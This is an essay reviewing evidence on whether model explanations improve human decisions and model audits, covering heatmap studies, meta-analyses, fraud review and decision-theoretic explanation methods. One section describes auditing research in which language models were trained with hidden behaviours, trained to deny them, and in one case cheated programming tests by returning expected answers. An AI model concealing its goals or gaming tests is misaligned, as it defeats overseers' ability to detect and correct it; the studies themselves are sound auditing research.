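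Im and colleagues regard the oracle as an approximate upper limit on how much heat maps could help. It is a limit on the information in the maps, and is weaker evidence of how easily people can read them. Participants had to work out the rules from 32 examples, and their interpretations varied widely. One thought that a model looked for "long horizontal smears", another that it preferred smooth lines. A less informative map with a clear legend might have helped more. In the SimEvals experiments, where people practised with feedback, SHAP did help them detect faulty training data.

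For counterfactual simulation, the oracle map highlighted a vehicle if the model had detected a train or bus, and random spots if it had not. Participants already knew the model's prediction and could see the vehicle, so an ideal reasoner would have learned nothing from the map. The failure to find a benefit on this task therefore does not show that people ignored good information.

Explanations may even have distracted people from a simple pattern. If the model had not detected a train or bus, blurring the image did not change its prediction. Five of the six people without explanations mentioned this when describing the model, compared with four of the 12 who had the oracle and three of the 24 who had SmoothGrad or GradCAM. A gap as large as that between the first and last groups would arise by chance about once in 500 experiments, although the researchers compared several such descriptions,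 which makes it more likely that one would show a large gap by chance. On the other task, the oracle seems to have helped people describe the models. Five of 12 noticed that one model mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with one of six without explanations.

Even a complete and exact explanation can fail to help people find a model's faults. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could see every coefficient of a linear model of house prices and still struggled to spot the model's mistakes.

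### An audit for toxic training data

Auditors of language models look for faults that a heat map over the input would rarely reveal, such as a hidden goal or harmful training data. Guo and colleagues tested whether features from a sparse autoencoder help detect harmful training data. They trained two small language models, one on toxic online comments and one on harmless comments. For each test text, they picked one of the models at random and had it continue the text. A judge saw the text, the continuation and descriptions of the one to five most important features, and scored 1 for correctly identifying which model had written the continuation.

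No people took part. The language model Qwen3-14B wrote the descriptions of the features and also acted as the judge, with and without them.

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The theoretic value rose until the third feature and then levelled off. Three features gave an ideal agent about 96% of the value available from everything the judge saw. The judge's accuracy kept rising with the fourth and fifth features but stayed well below the benchmark. Guo and colleagues conclude that the judge missed usable information, and suggest training as a remedy.

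The benchmark needs a different interpretation here than in the biopsy problem. Guo and colleagues define it as what an ideal agent can achieve from the input alone, which is enough when a single known model produces the output. In the audit, the model that continued each text was chosen at random, so the text alone contains no information about the state, and the definition taken literally would give a theoretic value of zero. All the evidence is in the continuation and the features. If the features come from the chosen model's own activations, nobody could compute them from the text and the continuation.

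By the literal definition, the theoretic value is the same for every explanation, but the reported values rise with the number of features shown. The clustering method probably explains the difference. Each input cluster also reveals the output and the explanation cluster, so the estimated benchmark describes an agent who sees all three. This benchmark is a fair upper limit for a judge who also saw all three, but it is no longer an upper limit for every possible explanation, because a tool that extracted something else from the activations could raise it. A researcher therefore could not use it to reject the task before choosing a tool.

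The measured gain could partly come from the prompts' wording, because only the prompt with features began by telling Qwen3-14B that it was a security analyst examining a language model. This difference probably mattered little, since showing one feature had no effect. Neither prompt stated how common each kind of model was, although Hullman says researchers must tell participants this. Both asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", which is not quite the same as whether it had learned from toxic comments.

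A gain of 0.04 per text could be worth much more to a real auditor, who can test the same model on many texts. If an auditor is right about each text 54% of the time, whichever model she is examining, and her errors are independent, the majority of 501 judgements will be right 96% of the time. But her errors may not be independent, because feature descriptions that mislead her about one kind of text may do so every time that kind comes up.

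### Auditing agents with and without interpretability tools

In a harder kind of test, the auditor does not know what fault to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game like this with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four human teams found the objective. Such games are difficult to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot play again. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Neither figure shows how much the interpretability tools contributed, which requires a comparison with agents that lack them.

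*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers implanted each behaviour by training some versions on sample conversations that displayed it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method.

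The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

Five of the tools read or changed the model's internal activations. One used sparse autoencoder features, and another was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. The table shows the average effect of these five tools on the agent's success.

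| How the researchers implanted the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

The four changes average almost exactly zero. Much of the loss comes from one tool, which altered the model's activations and was meant to make the model more honest. With it, the agent's success fell to 22.3%. The other four tools must have averaged about 39%, a few points above chat alone. Sparse autoencoder features brought little benefit for any type of model.

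Tools that needed no access to activations did much better. The best one raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. When the agent had to write the passages itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because in two thirds of its runs it never used the tool. But no tool added more than 2.1 points when the researchers had implanted a behaviour through conversations and used the stronger training against admitting it.

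Features helped much more in some cases than they did on average. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific legislation came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoder features, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. An independent value can miss this kind of benefit, since the features helped mainly by prompting questions. But the agent succeeded in 14 of the 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with the passage-writing tool. The features would therefore look very valuable compared with chat alone, but an auditor who already had the passage-writing tool could gain at most one more successful run in 16 from them.

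Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often revealed relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Tools could also distract the agent. The tool meant to make models honest often led them to claim faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these.

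The results also depend on the scoring, which did not penalise wrong guesses. An agent that found the hidden behaviour and made nine false accusations therefore scored as well as one that named it with certainty. A company that had to investigate every accusation would place less value on tools that produce false leads. More capable agents than Claude Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the same evidence.

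Implanted behaviours may also not resemble faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after additional training. It identified the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This advantage may depend on the training having been narrow. A fault that developed gradually throughout a model's training might leave a less readable trace in the activations.

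Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models, rather than implanting it, and edits the prompts to discover what causes it. They then asked agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Both groups were shown the strange behaviour and had to work out its cause, so the result does not rule out the benefit seen in the regulation case, where the agent used the features to decide where to look.

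## Decisions made with a model's advice

Unlike an auditor, who studies the model itself, a doctor or a loan officer has to decide about a patient or an applicant, and sees the explanation next to the model's advice. To measure what the explanation adds, a researcher has to compare people who get both the advice and the explanation with people who get only the advice. If the comparison group gets no advice, the measured difference includes the effect of the advice as well as that of the explanation.

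The measured benefit of an explanation can differ greatly depending on whether it is compared with no help or with the model's verdict alone. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Their accuracy was 51.1% without help, 61.9% with a model's verdict on each review, and 72.5% with the verdict and a heatmap of the words that most influenced it. The verdict and heatmap together raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, of which 10.6 came from adding the heatmap.

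*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had no help, a model's prediction alone, or a prediction with an Anchor rule explaining it. Of the 300 participants, half judged from census records whether someone had a high income, and half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. On the census task, people with the prediction and a rule did much better than people without help (p < 0.001), so a researcher with only those two groups would have reported a success. But people with the prediction alone also did better than those without help, and the two advised groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly.

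### What the meta-analyses compare

Guo and colleagues support their case with *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Of these effect sizes, 142 (38%) come from conditions with explanations. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation among participants, which lets researchers combine studies that measured different things. Guo and colleagues instead describe the meta-analysis as covering 370 studies, roughly half of which provided explanations.

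People working with an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.62 standard deviations when the AI came with an explanation and by 0.65 when it did not. The difference was not significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give explanations less attention. But each figure compares people with an AI to people working alone, and the two figures come from largely different experiments. If researchers tended to add explanations when the task was hard or the model was weak, a real benefit from explanations could fail to show up.

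*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same team, shows how fragile this kind of evidence is. The team used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. This time, people gained more from an AI that gave explanations (p = 0.002). One possible reason is that a language model's explanation can contain facts and arguments the reader lacked. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics of the experiments one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, and they do not treat the results as causal. They also found that online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. If studies of professionals and students included explanations more often than studies of crowdworkers, explanations would appear to help even if they had no effect.

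Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, isolates the effect of explanations. The meta-analysis covers 33 experiments in which participants chose between two answers and each condition had different participants. It excludes experiments in which people predicted the model's output.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation vs no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
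| Advice with explanation vs advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactual examples | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The second row combines 68 comparisons with 7,706 participants. The effect is small, and it is largest in the least reliable studies. Without these high-risk studies, it falls to 0.07 and the interval includes zero. Of the three types of explanation, only feature attributions have a significant benefit, but the differences between the types are not significant.

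In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was about 11 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about one more correct decision in every hundred. That could be worthwhile for a hospital that reads 100,000 X-rays a year, if the heatmaps do not slow the radiologists down. Most experiments are far too small to detect it. A study would need about 1,900 people with the explanation and 1,900 without it to have an 80% chance of doing so.

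An average also hides differences between tasks. When Haag removed five outlying results, the average hardly changed, but the share of the variation that chance could not explain fell from 50% to 15%. Most of the 68 results are therefore consistent with a small common effect, and a few tasks or explanations did much better or worse than the rest.

### Two studies with opposite results

Guo and colleagues re-analysed two experiments, Lai and Tan's and the one in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), to see whether their measures could account for such differences. In the second, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The table gives the behavioural value of each explanation, measured as the change in the share of correct answers.

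| Reviews | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | Heatmap of the model's ten most important words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Hotels | Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Hotels | Random words highlighted | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Books | Highlights for the model's preferred answer | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Books | Highlights for both answers | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
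| Books | Adaptive (switches between the two) | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Books | Explanations by experts | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Beers | Highlights for the model's preferred answer | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beers | Highlights for both answers | −0.02 | −0.03 to −0.01 |
| Beers | Adaptive (switches between the two) | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Beers | Explanations by experts | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

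Lai and Tan's control group got no help. The gains in the table are instead relative to people who saw only the model's verdict, which is the right comparison. Compared with the control group, the heatmap would have appeared to add 0.21.

For the hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues find that people's decisions without an explanation captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Their figures imply that an ideal agent would be right almost every time, which is probably too optimistic, since Lai and Tan's model was right 87% of the time and Arora and colleagues' neural network did only slightly better on the same kind of task. But even 87% is far above what people achieved, so they still had much room to improve.

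For the book and beer reviews, nearly all the explanations had an independent human-complementary value close to zero, meaning that an ideal agent who already had people's decisions would have learned almost nothing more from the explanations alone. An explanation with no independent value can still direct people to something in the text that they missed, so Guo and colleagues go too far when they say that their method would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the study.

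#### What the random highlights imply

Randomly chosen words give no clue to whether a review is fake, yet highlighting them raised accuracy by about 7 points, and the interval for this gain overlaps with those for the real explanations. This is probably because all three explanations made people more willing to accept the model's verdict. Participants accepted 73.4% of verdicts with random highlights and 78.7% with the real heatmap, both significantly more than with the verdict alone. The model was right 87% of the time and unaided people were barely better than chance, so almost anything that persuaded them to accept more verdicts would have raised their accuracy.

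The published figures also show how little the heatmap helped people notice the model's mistakes. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong verdict gives the right answer, so

accuracy = 0.87 × (share of right verdicts accepted) + 0.13 × (share of wrong verdicts rejected)

People with the heatmap accepted 78.7% of verdicts and were right 72.5% of the time, which implies they accepted about 79% of the right verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones. If they had accepted 78.7% of verdicts at random, they would have been right 71.2% of the time, so telling good advice from bad added only about one percentage point.

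Lai and Tan argue that the real heatmap contained something useful because people accepted significantly more of the model's verdicts with it than with random highlights. Acceptance was 5.3 points higher. If that increase had been spread evenly over right and wrong verdicts, it would have raised accuracy by 3.9 points, and the actual difference in accuracy was about 3 points. The real highlights were more convincing, but these numbers don't show that they were more informative. Heatmaps shown without a verdict improved accuracy only slightly over no help at all, which also suggests that the highlights gave people little useful information.

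Random highlighting had a behavioural value of 0.07 under Guo and colleagues' definition, so a positive value does not prove that people learned anything from an explanation. Researchers can test whether they did by showing another group a fake explanation that looks like the real one, much as a drug trial gives some patients a placebo.

She should also choose the advice-only condition with care. Another group in the hotel study saw no explanations but did see a statement that the model was about 87% accurate. They were right 74.6% of the time, slightly more often than people with the heatmap, and finished faster than any other group, averaging 8.3 minutes. If everyone had known the model's accuracy from the start, the heatmap might have added nothing. Bansal and colleagues' comparison group saw the model's confidence in each prediction, which may be partly why the explanations added so little.

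#### How the same persuasion can help or do nothing

Bansal and colleagues deliberately used a model about as accurate as their participants. They found that explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether those were right or wrong. Explanations seem to have influenced people in the same way in the hotel study, but the effect on accuracy was very different.

Persuasion matters only when a person and a model disagree. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 16% of cases, and only the person is right in another 16%. Someone who gives way to the model more often will, on average, gain as many correct answers as she loses. In the hotel study, people alone were right 51.1% of the time and the model 87%. If their errors were independent, the model would be right in 86% of disagreements, so people who gave way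 more often would usually gain more correct answers than they lost.

Persuasion alone could thus produce a gain of several points in one study and none in the other. A convincing explanation would also lower accuracy if the model were worse than its users. A company that tested heatmaps with an excellent model and then used them with a poor one could do harm, even though the heatmaps had passed its test.

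### Fraud review, where mistakes cost money

Most of these experiments count correct answers and treat all mistakes alike. Fraud review is closer to a real decision problem because each mistake costs money. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested three attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then also with the model's score, and finally with an explanation as well.

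The analysts were more accurate with any of the three explanation methods than with the score alone. But they were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw neither score nor explanation, so the explanations recovered only some of the accuracy lost by showing the score. The company would still have to decide whether the time saved was worth the lost accuracy, which requires a utility function that includes both.

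More accurate decisions can also lose more money. Suppose every order is worth $200. A company loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent order and $20 in profit when it declines a genuine one. If an explanation leads the company to decline five fewer genuine orders out of 100 but approve one more fraudulent order, accuracy rises by four percentage points while the company loses an extra $100.

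*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the fraud study with a design closer to the analysts' real work, including a monetary measure of performance. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three methods improved on what the analysts achieved without explanations. They conclude that seemingly trivial design choices had produced the earlier benefit. The two studies differ in several ways, so the change of measure may not be the main reason for the different result. But the second design is the better guide for a company deciding whether to pay for explanations.

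### Heatmaps that helped inspectors and radiologists

The best evidence that attributions can improve decisions comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). It reports two preregistered experiments with people doing tasks from their own jobs. Factory workers inspected images of electronic products for defects, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. In both experiments, one group saw only an AI's assessment, while the other also saw a heatmap.

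| Participants | Assessments | Gain from the heatmap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 9,600 | 7.7 | 3.3 to 12.0 |
| Radiologists | 5,650 | 4.7 | 1.1 to 8.3 |

These results deserve more weight than those of most experiments with online participants. The researchers made the right comparison and committed to an analysis in advance, and the participants knew what a defect or a lesion looks like. That knowledge probably matters a great deal. An inspector can look at the spot a heatmap marks on a circuit board and see whether anything is wrong, but a reader has no way to check whether the word "my", marked in a hotel review, is a sign of fraud. The inspection heatmaps largely meet Fok and Weld's condition that an explanation should let people verify advice.

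Neither experiment had a group with a random heatmap, so persuasion may account for some of the gain. The finding would be more useful if the heatmaps had helped people overrule the AI when it was wrong as well as follow it when it was right. A misplaced highlight could do this by showing an inspector that the AI had reacted to a reflection or a speck of dust.

The explanations that helped people were ones they could compare with something in front of them. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, people could see at a glance that a suggestion was wrong if the highlighted route ran through a wall. This pattern is a reasonable guide to where explanations are worth testing, though it rests on a small number of experiments.

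### Why so many studies find no benefit

A study may find no benefit from explanations because the task left little room for improvement or because too few people took part. Participants may also have trusted the model too much, or pursued a different goal from the one the researcher scored. These problems need different remedies, and researchers cannot identify which one occurred from an average difference between two groups.

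Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task probably had the first two problems together. People without help were right 63.7% of the time and the model was right 69.2% of the time, so even someone who copied every prediction would have gained only 5.5 percentage points. With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of about 9 points, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. It could therefore reliably detect a benefit from explanations only if that benefit was nearly as large as the gain from copying the model. Alufaisan and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium-sized effects, but the average effect in Haag's meta-analysis is much smaller.

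Small samples cannot explain the results for books and beers, where the intervals are narrow enough to rule out gains of more than about two points. Over-reliance is a better explanation, because Bansal and colleagues saw people accept more wrong recommendations as well as more right ones.

Researchers have to report people's accuracy separately for right and wrong advice to detect over-reliance. An explanation that is merely persuasive will raise accuracy when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong. One that helps people judge the advice will raise accuracy in at least one of these cases without lowering it in the other. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, participants followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations did not significantly improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

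Explanations can also affect people differently. In an experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), explanations of single predictions made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the effect depended on people's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Explanations reduced over-reliance among people who scored low on it and increased over-reliance among those who scored high. Because these effects are opposite, their average across both groups could easily be near zero.

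#### Scoring people by a rule they do not know

Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that researchers often fail to give participants enough information to identify the right decision. Of their criticisms, this is the hardest to rule out after an experiment has been run. In the reoffending task, Alufaisan and colleagues counted all correct answers equally and paid everyone $4, however well they did. A participant might think it is twice as bad to wrongly label someone a future criminal as to miss someone who will reoffend. She would then predict reoffending only when she put its probability above two thirds. If an explanation correctly moved her estimate from 40% to 60%, her belief would improve, but her answer would stay the same and the experiment would record no benefit.

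Participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, so many may have guessed that only accuracy counted. Asking them for probabilities as well as answers would settle whether they did. If an explanation improved only the probabilities, that would show that people were applying a different standard.

Lai and Tan avoided this mismatch by paying participants two cents for each correct answer, but the incentive was weak. The heatmap helped participants get about two more answers right out of 20, which added about four cents to a fixed payment of a dollar.

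Their participants lacked a different piece of the decision problem, the model's accuracy. Without it, even an ideal agent cannot know whether to accept the model's verdict. When people were told the model's accuracy, their own accuracy rose by 12.7 points, more than with any of the explanations. Some of the low performance with the verdict alone therefore came from this missing information.

Missing information is only part of the problem, because people can also misunderstand the accuracy figures they are given. Lai and Tan told another group, falsely, that the model was right only 50% of the time, which would make its verdicts worthless. These participants still accepted more verdicts than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. When the screen added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", the difference was no longer significant. A researcher who had given only the percentage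 would have wrongly assumed that participants understood it.

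## Explanations computed from the user's goals

In the experiments so far, researchers computed an explanation without considering the user's decision, then measured whether it helped her. A few methods instead compute the explanation from her decision problem. This idea is older than most work on explainable AI. Horvitz and Barry (1995) used it in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* to choose what NASA's flight engineers should see on their screens.

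### Choosing what an operator sees

The engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's two large manoeuvring engines and three banks of small thrusters. If a problem appeared while an engine was firing, they had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn, halt it or redirect fuel. They had to do this while dividing their attention among dozens of pressures, temperatures and voltages. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and halting too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

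Horvitz and Barry define the expected value of revealing an extra reading e to someone who already sees the readings D:

EVRI(e) = E[u(a(D + e), s) | all readings] − E[u(a(D), s) | all readings]

Here a(D) is the action an expert would choose from the displayed readings alone. The computer evaluates that action using the probabilities it calculates from every reading it has. The usual value of information is an average over possible readings, but the computer already has the value of e, so it does not need to average. As a result, revealing a true reading can have a negative value.

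Suppose continuing an engine burn has a utility of −100 if the engine is failing and 0 if it is not, while halting always has a utility of −20. An expert then halts the burn if she thinks the chance of failure is above 20%. She puts that chance at 5% before seeing the pressure gauge and at 40% after a low reading. The computer also has the gauge's recent history, which shows whether the gauge is faulty.

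| | Gauge is probably faulty | Engine is probably failing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of engine failure, from all readings | 2% | 90% |
| Expected utility of continuing | −2 | −90 |
| Expected utility of halting | −20 | −20 |
| Value of revealing the low pressure | −18 | +70 |

In the first case, the low reading alone would make her halt a safe burn. If the display also showed the gauge's history, she would continue, and revealing both the reading and the history would have a value of zero. In the second case, the history would not change her decision to halt, but reading it would take time. If the delay lowered the utility of halting from −20 to −30, showing the history would have a net value of −10.

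For operators who are not experts, Horvitz and Barry replace a(D) with a model of what the operator would probably do. At NASA, people who trained flight engineers built such models by starting from an expert's model of the engine and removing the distinctions that trainees had not yet learned. Building these models took a lot of work, so Horvitz and Barry recommended them mainly for training. During missions, only experts made the decisions.

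A prototype used the calculation to highlight important readings in colour. In the simplest version, the computer calculates the effect of hiding one reading at a time. If two gauges show the same drop in pressure, hiding either one changes nothing, so neither is highlighted, although hiding both could be disastrous. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about the system, but give no measurements of whether it improved their decisions.

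### The explanation game

NASA's computer had an expert's model of the engine and only had to choose what to show. With a machine-learning model, somebody must also find out how the model behaves. David Watson and Luciano Floridi describe this as a cooperative game. Alice wants to know why a model made a certain prediction, and Bob, who can run the model as often as he likes, tries to help her.

Alice first tells Bob which other prediction she had expected or wanted, and what kind of features she can understand, such as shapes instead of pixels. She also describes her decision, including her possible actions, her utilities and how likely she thinks various hypotheses about the model are. Each round has three steps:

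1. Bob translates the model's inputs into features Alice understands and trains a simpler model to imitate the original.
2. Alice asks what-if questions about Bob's model and learns to predict the answers.
3. She updates her beliefs and finds the action with the highest expected utility.

Accuracy is how well Bob's model matches the original, and simplicity is how well Alice can predict Bob's model. Relevance is the expected utility of her best action, given her new beliefs. Bob could get perfect accuracy by giving Alice the original network's formula, but she could not use it to predict anything.

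Relevance matters when several explanations are equally accurate and simple. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy, and it refuses Alice, who is black and poor. Bob could explain the refusal by her wealth or by her race, and either explanation alone would wrongly predict the bank's decision for one of the four types of applicant. Suing the bank is worth 5 to Alice if race was the reason and −1 if wealth was, and not suing is worth 0. Suppose each explanation makes her 90% sure of the reason it gives. If Bob gives the wealth explanation, she does not sue, so its relevance is 0. If he gives the race explanation, she sues and expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4.

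Watson and Floridi look for the Pareto frontier, the explanations that Bob cannot improve on one score without losing on another, and let Alice choose among them rather than combining the three scores. They argue that the players will almost surely reach this frontier if three conditions hold. Both players' models must come from classes limited enough that errors on samples approach the true errors as data accumulate, the data must be able to settle the what-if questions, and Alice must be an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Reaching the frontier quickly also requires every step to be quick, but the first may be slow because, with 30 features, Bob could choose among more than a billion subsets to show Alice.

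Even then, every explanation on the frontier may be too inaccurate or too complicated for Alice, who would have to lower her standards or change what she asked for. The argument also assumes that Alice reasons perfectly, so we can learn little from it about how much real people would benefit.

The relevance score is calculated from Alice's beliefs after the explanation, even if they are false, so a lie can score well. If the bank looked only at wealth, telling her that race was the reason would still score 4.4 for relevance, although suing would leave her worse off by 1. The accuracy score is meant to catch the lie, since the race rule would be wrong for half the types of applicant. Horvitz and Barry's measure avoids this weakness by evaluating her decision to sue using everything Bob knows, so the lie would score −1.

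### Rational Shapley values

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, applies the same idea to feature attribution. SHAP normally compares an applicant with everyone in the data. Watson lets the user's beliefs and preferences choose the reference group. A candidate group consists of cases with an outcome the user cares about, such as approval. She also says which features should stay as they are and how the others may vary. The method computes the Shapley scores φ for each candidate group and then the reward

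r = E[u(a\*, h) | φ]

where h is the unknown state and a\* is the user's best action after seeing the scores. It keeps the group with the highest reward.

Suppose Anna and Ben have the same file as the refused applicant in the first example, with two late payments, 65% of the card limit in use and an income of $50,000. The lender's model gives each of them 29 points, and they need 40. Anna has savings she could use to pay down her card. Ben has no savings but could take a second job. The loan is worth 10 to each of them. Matching a reference group's average subtracts 2 from that value for the feature each can easily change and 12 for the other.

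Suppose also that, after seeing the usual SHAP chart, they think matching the average applicant on the easier feature has a 30% chance of success. Their expected reward is then 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. If they instead see a comparison with approved applicants who differ from them in only one feature, they become certain what would work.

| Reference group | Late payments | Card use | Income | Total | Reward for Anna | Reward for Ben |
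|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −15 | −10 | −5 | −30 | 1 | 1 |
| Approved, same income and late payments, average card use 30% | 0 | −14 | 0 | −14 | 8 | 0 |
| Approved, same card use and late payments, average income $80,000 | 0 | 0 | −15 | −15 | 0 | 8 |

Anna's chart shows one bar, for card use, and Ben's shows one for income. Both charts correctly describe the same prediction, and Anna and Ben each get a loan by acting on their own chart. With the usual chart, Anna would have cut her card use to 40% and Ben would have raised his income to $60,000, and the lender would have refused both again, Anna with 39 points and Ben with 34.

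A counterfactual example would be even better for Anna, because it would show her that she can stop at 37%. Watson's method is more useful when approved applicants differ from the user in many ways, since the scores can summarise hundreds of them. His example is Ruth, a loan applicant in a German dataset. A model gives her a 0.73 chance of success, and the bank requires 0.74. The average is 0.70, so the usual Shapley scores would explain why she did slightly better than average. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants of the same gender and marital status. In this comparison, the length of her loan counts against her, while the amount counts slightly in her favour. She learns that she should ask for a shorter loan, but the bank would have to run the model again to check that this is enough.

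The scores also depend on how the free features vary. Watson recommends varying them independently of the fixed ones to audit the model itself, and according to cause and effect to plan a change. If Ben used part of his new income to pay down his card, lowering his card use by half a percentage point for each extra $1,000, each $1,000 would add 0.7 points instead of 0.5. He would then need about $16,000 more a year instead of $22,000.

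#### A reward for confidence

Watson proves that rational Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy the usual Shapley axioms and a new one, rationality, which requires the highest expected reward. The theorem adds little, because the proof treats any group that gives a lower reward than another as misspecified and therefore irrelevant to the user. The scores also may not be unique, since two groups can tie for the highest reward and give different scores.

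The reward has the same weakness as relevance in the explanation game. In another of Watson's examples, a young black defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, the program that rated him a high risk. Suing is worth 5 if the program is biased and −1 if it is not. He starts with a 50% probability of bias, so the expected value of suing is 2. The usual Shapley scores and the rational ones both support suing, but Watson prefers the rational ones because they make the defendant more confident of bias. Suppose one set of scores raises his probability of bias to 60% and the other to 90%. The rewards are 2.6 and 4.4, yet he sues either way and gets the same result. If the method judged his action by the best available evidence, as Horvitz and Barry do, both sets would receive the same reward.

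Watson considers a similar objection, that users could search for a reference group that confirms what they want to believe. He replies that sometimes no cases will fit the group they want, that statistical tests can expose results based on only a few cases, and that users must state their choices openly. These are sensible safeguards against a dishonest user, but the reward still favours encouraging scores when several large groups are available.

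### ILIV-SHAP: crediting what people have missed

Both of Watson's approaches require users to describe their beliefs. In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), the published version of their companion paper, Guo, Wu and colleagues instead infer what people know from their past decisions. Their method, ILIV-SHAP, scores each feature by how much it contributes to the payoff that a prediction adds beyond those decisions.

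Consider all the cases where the model predicts v. Let r_v(∅; D) be the average payoff in those cases of an ideal agent who sees only the human decision D. Let r_v(v′; D) be its average payoff if it also receives the prediction v′ and believes it. The instance-level information value is

ILIV_v(v′; D) = r_v(v′; D) − r_v(∅; D)

If v′ is the true prediction v, this is the human-complementary value of that one prediction. If v′ is some other number, it misinforms the agent, and the value can be negative. The score of feature i, out of m features, is

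φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [ILIV_f(x)(g(S ∪ {i}); D) − ILIV_f(x)(g(S); D)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, f(x) is the model's prediction, and g(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one improves the ideal agent's payoff, and averages these improvements over every possible order. SHAP does the same with the prediction in place of the payoff. A positive SHAP score for a house's age means that age raised the predicted price, while a positive ILIV-SHAP score means that age moved the prediction towards a better decision.

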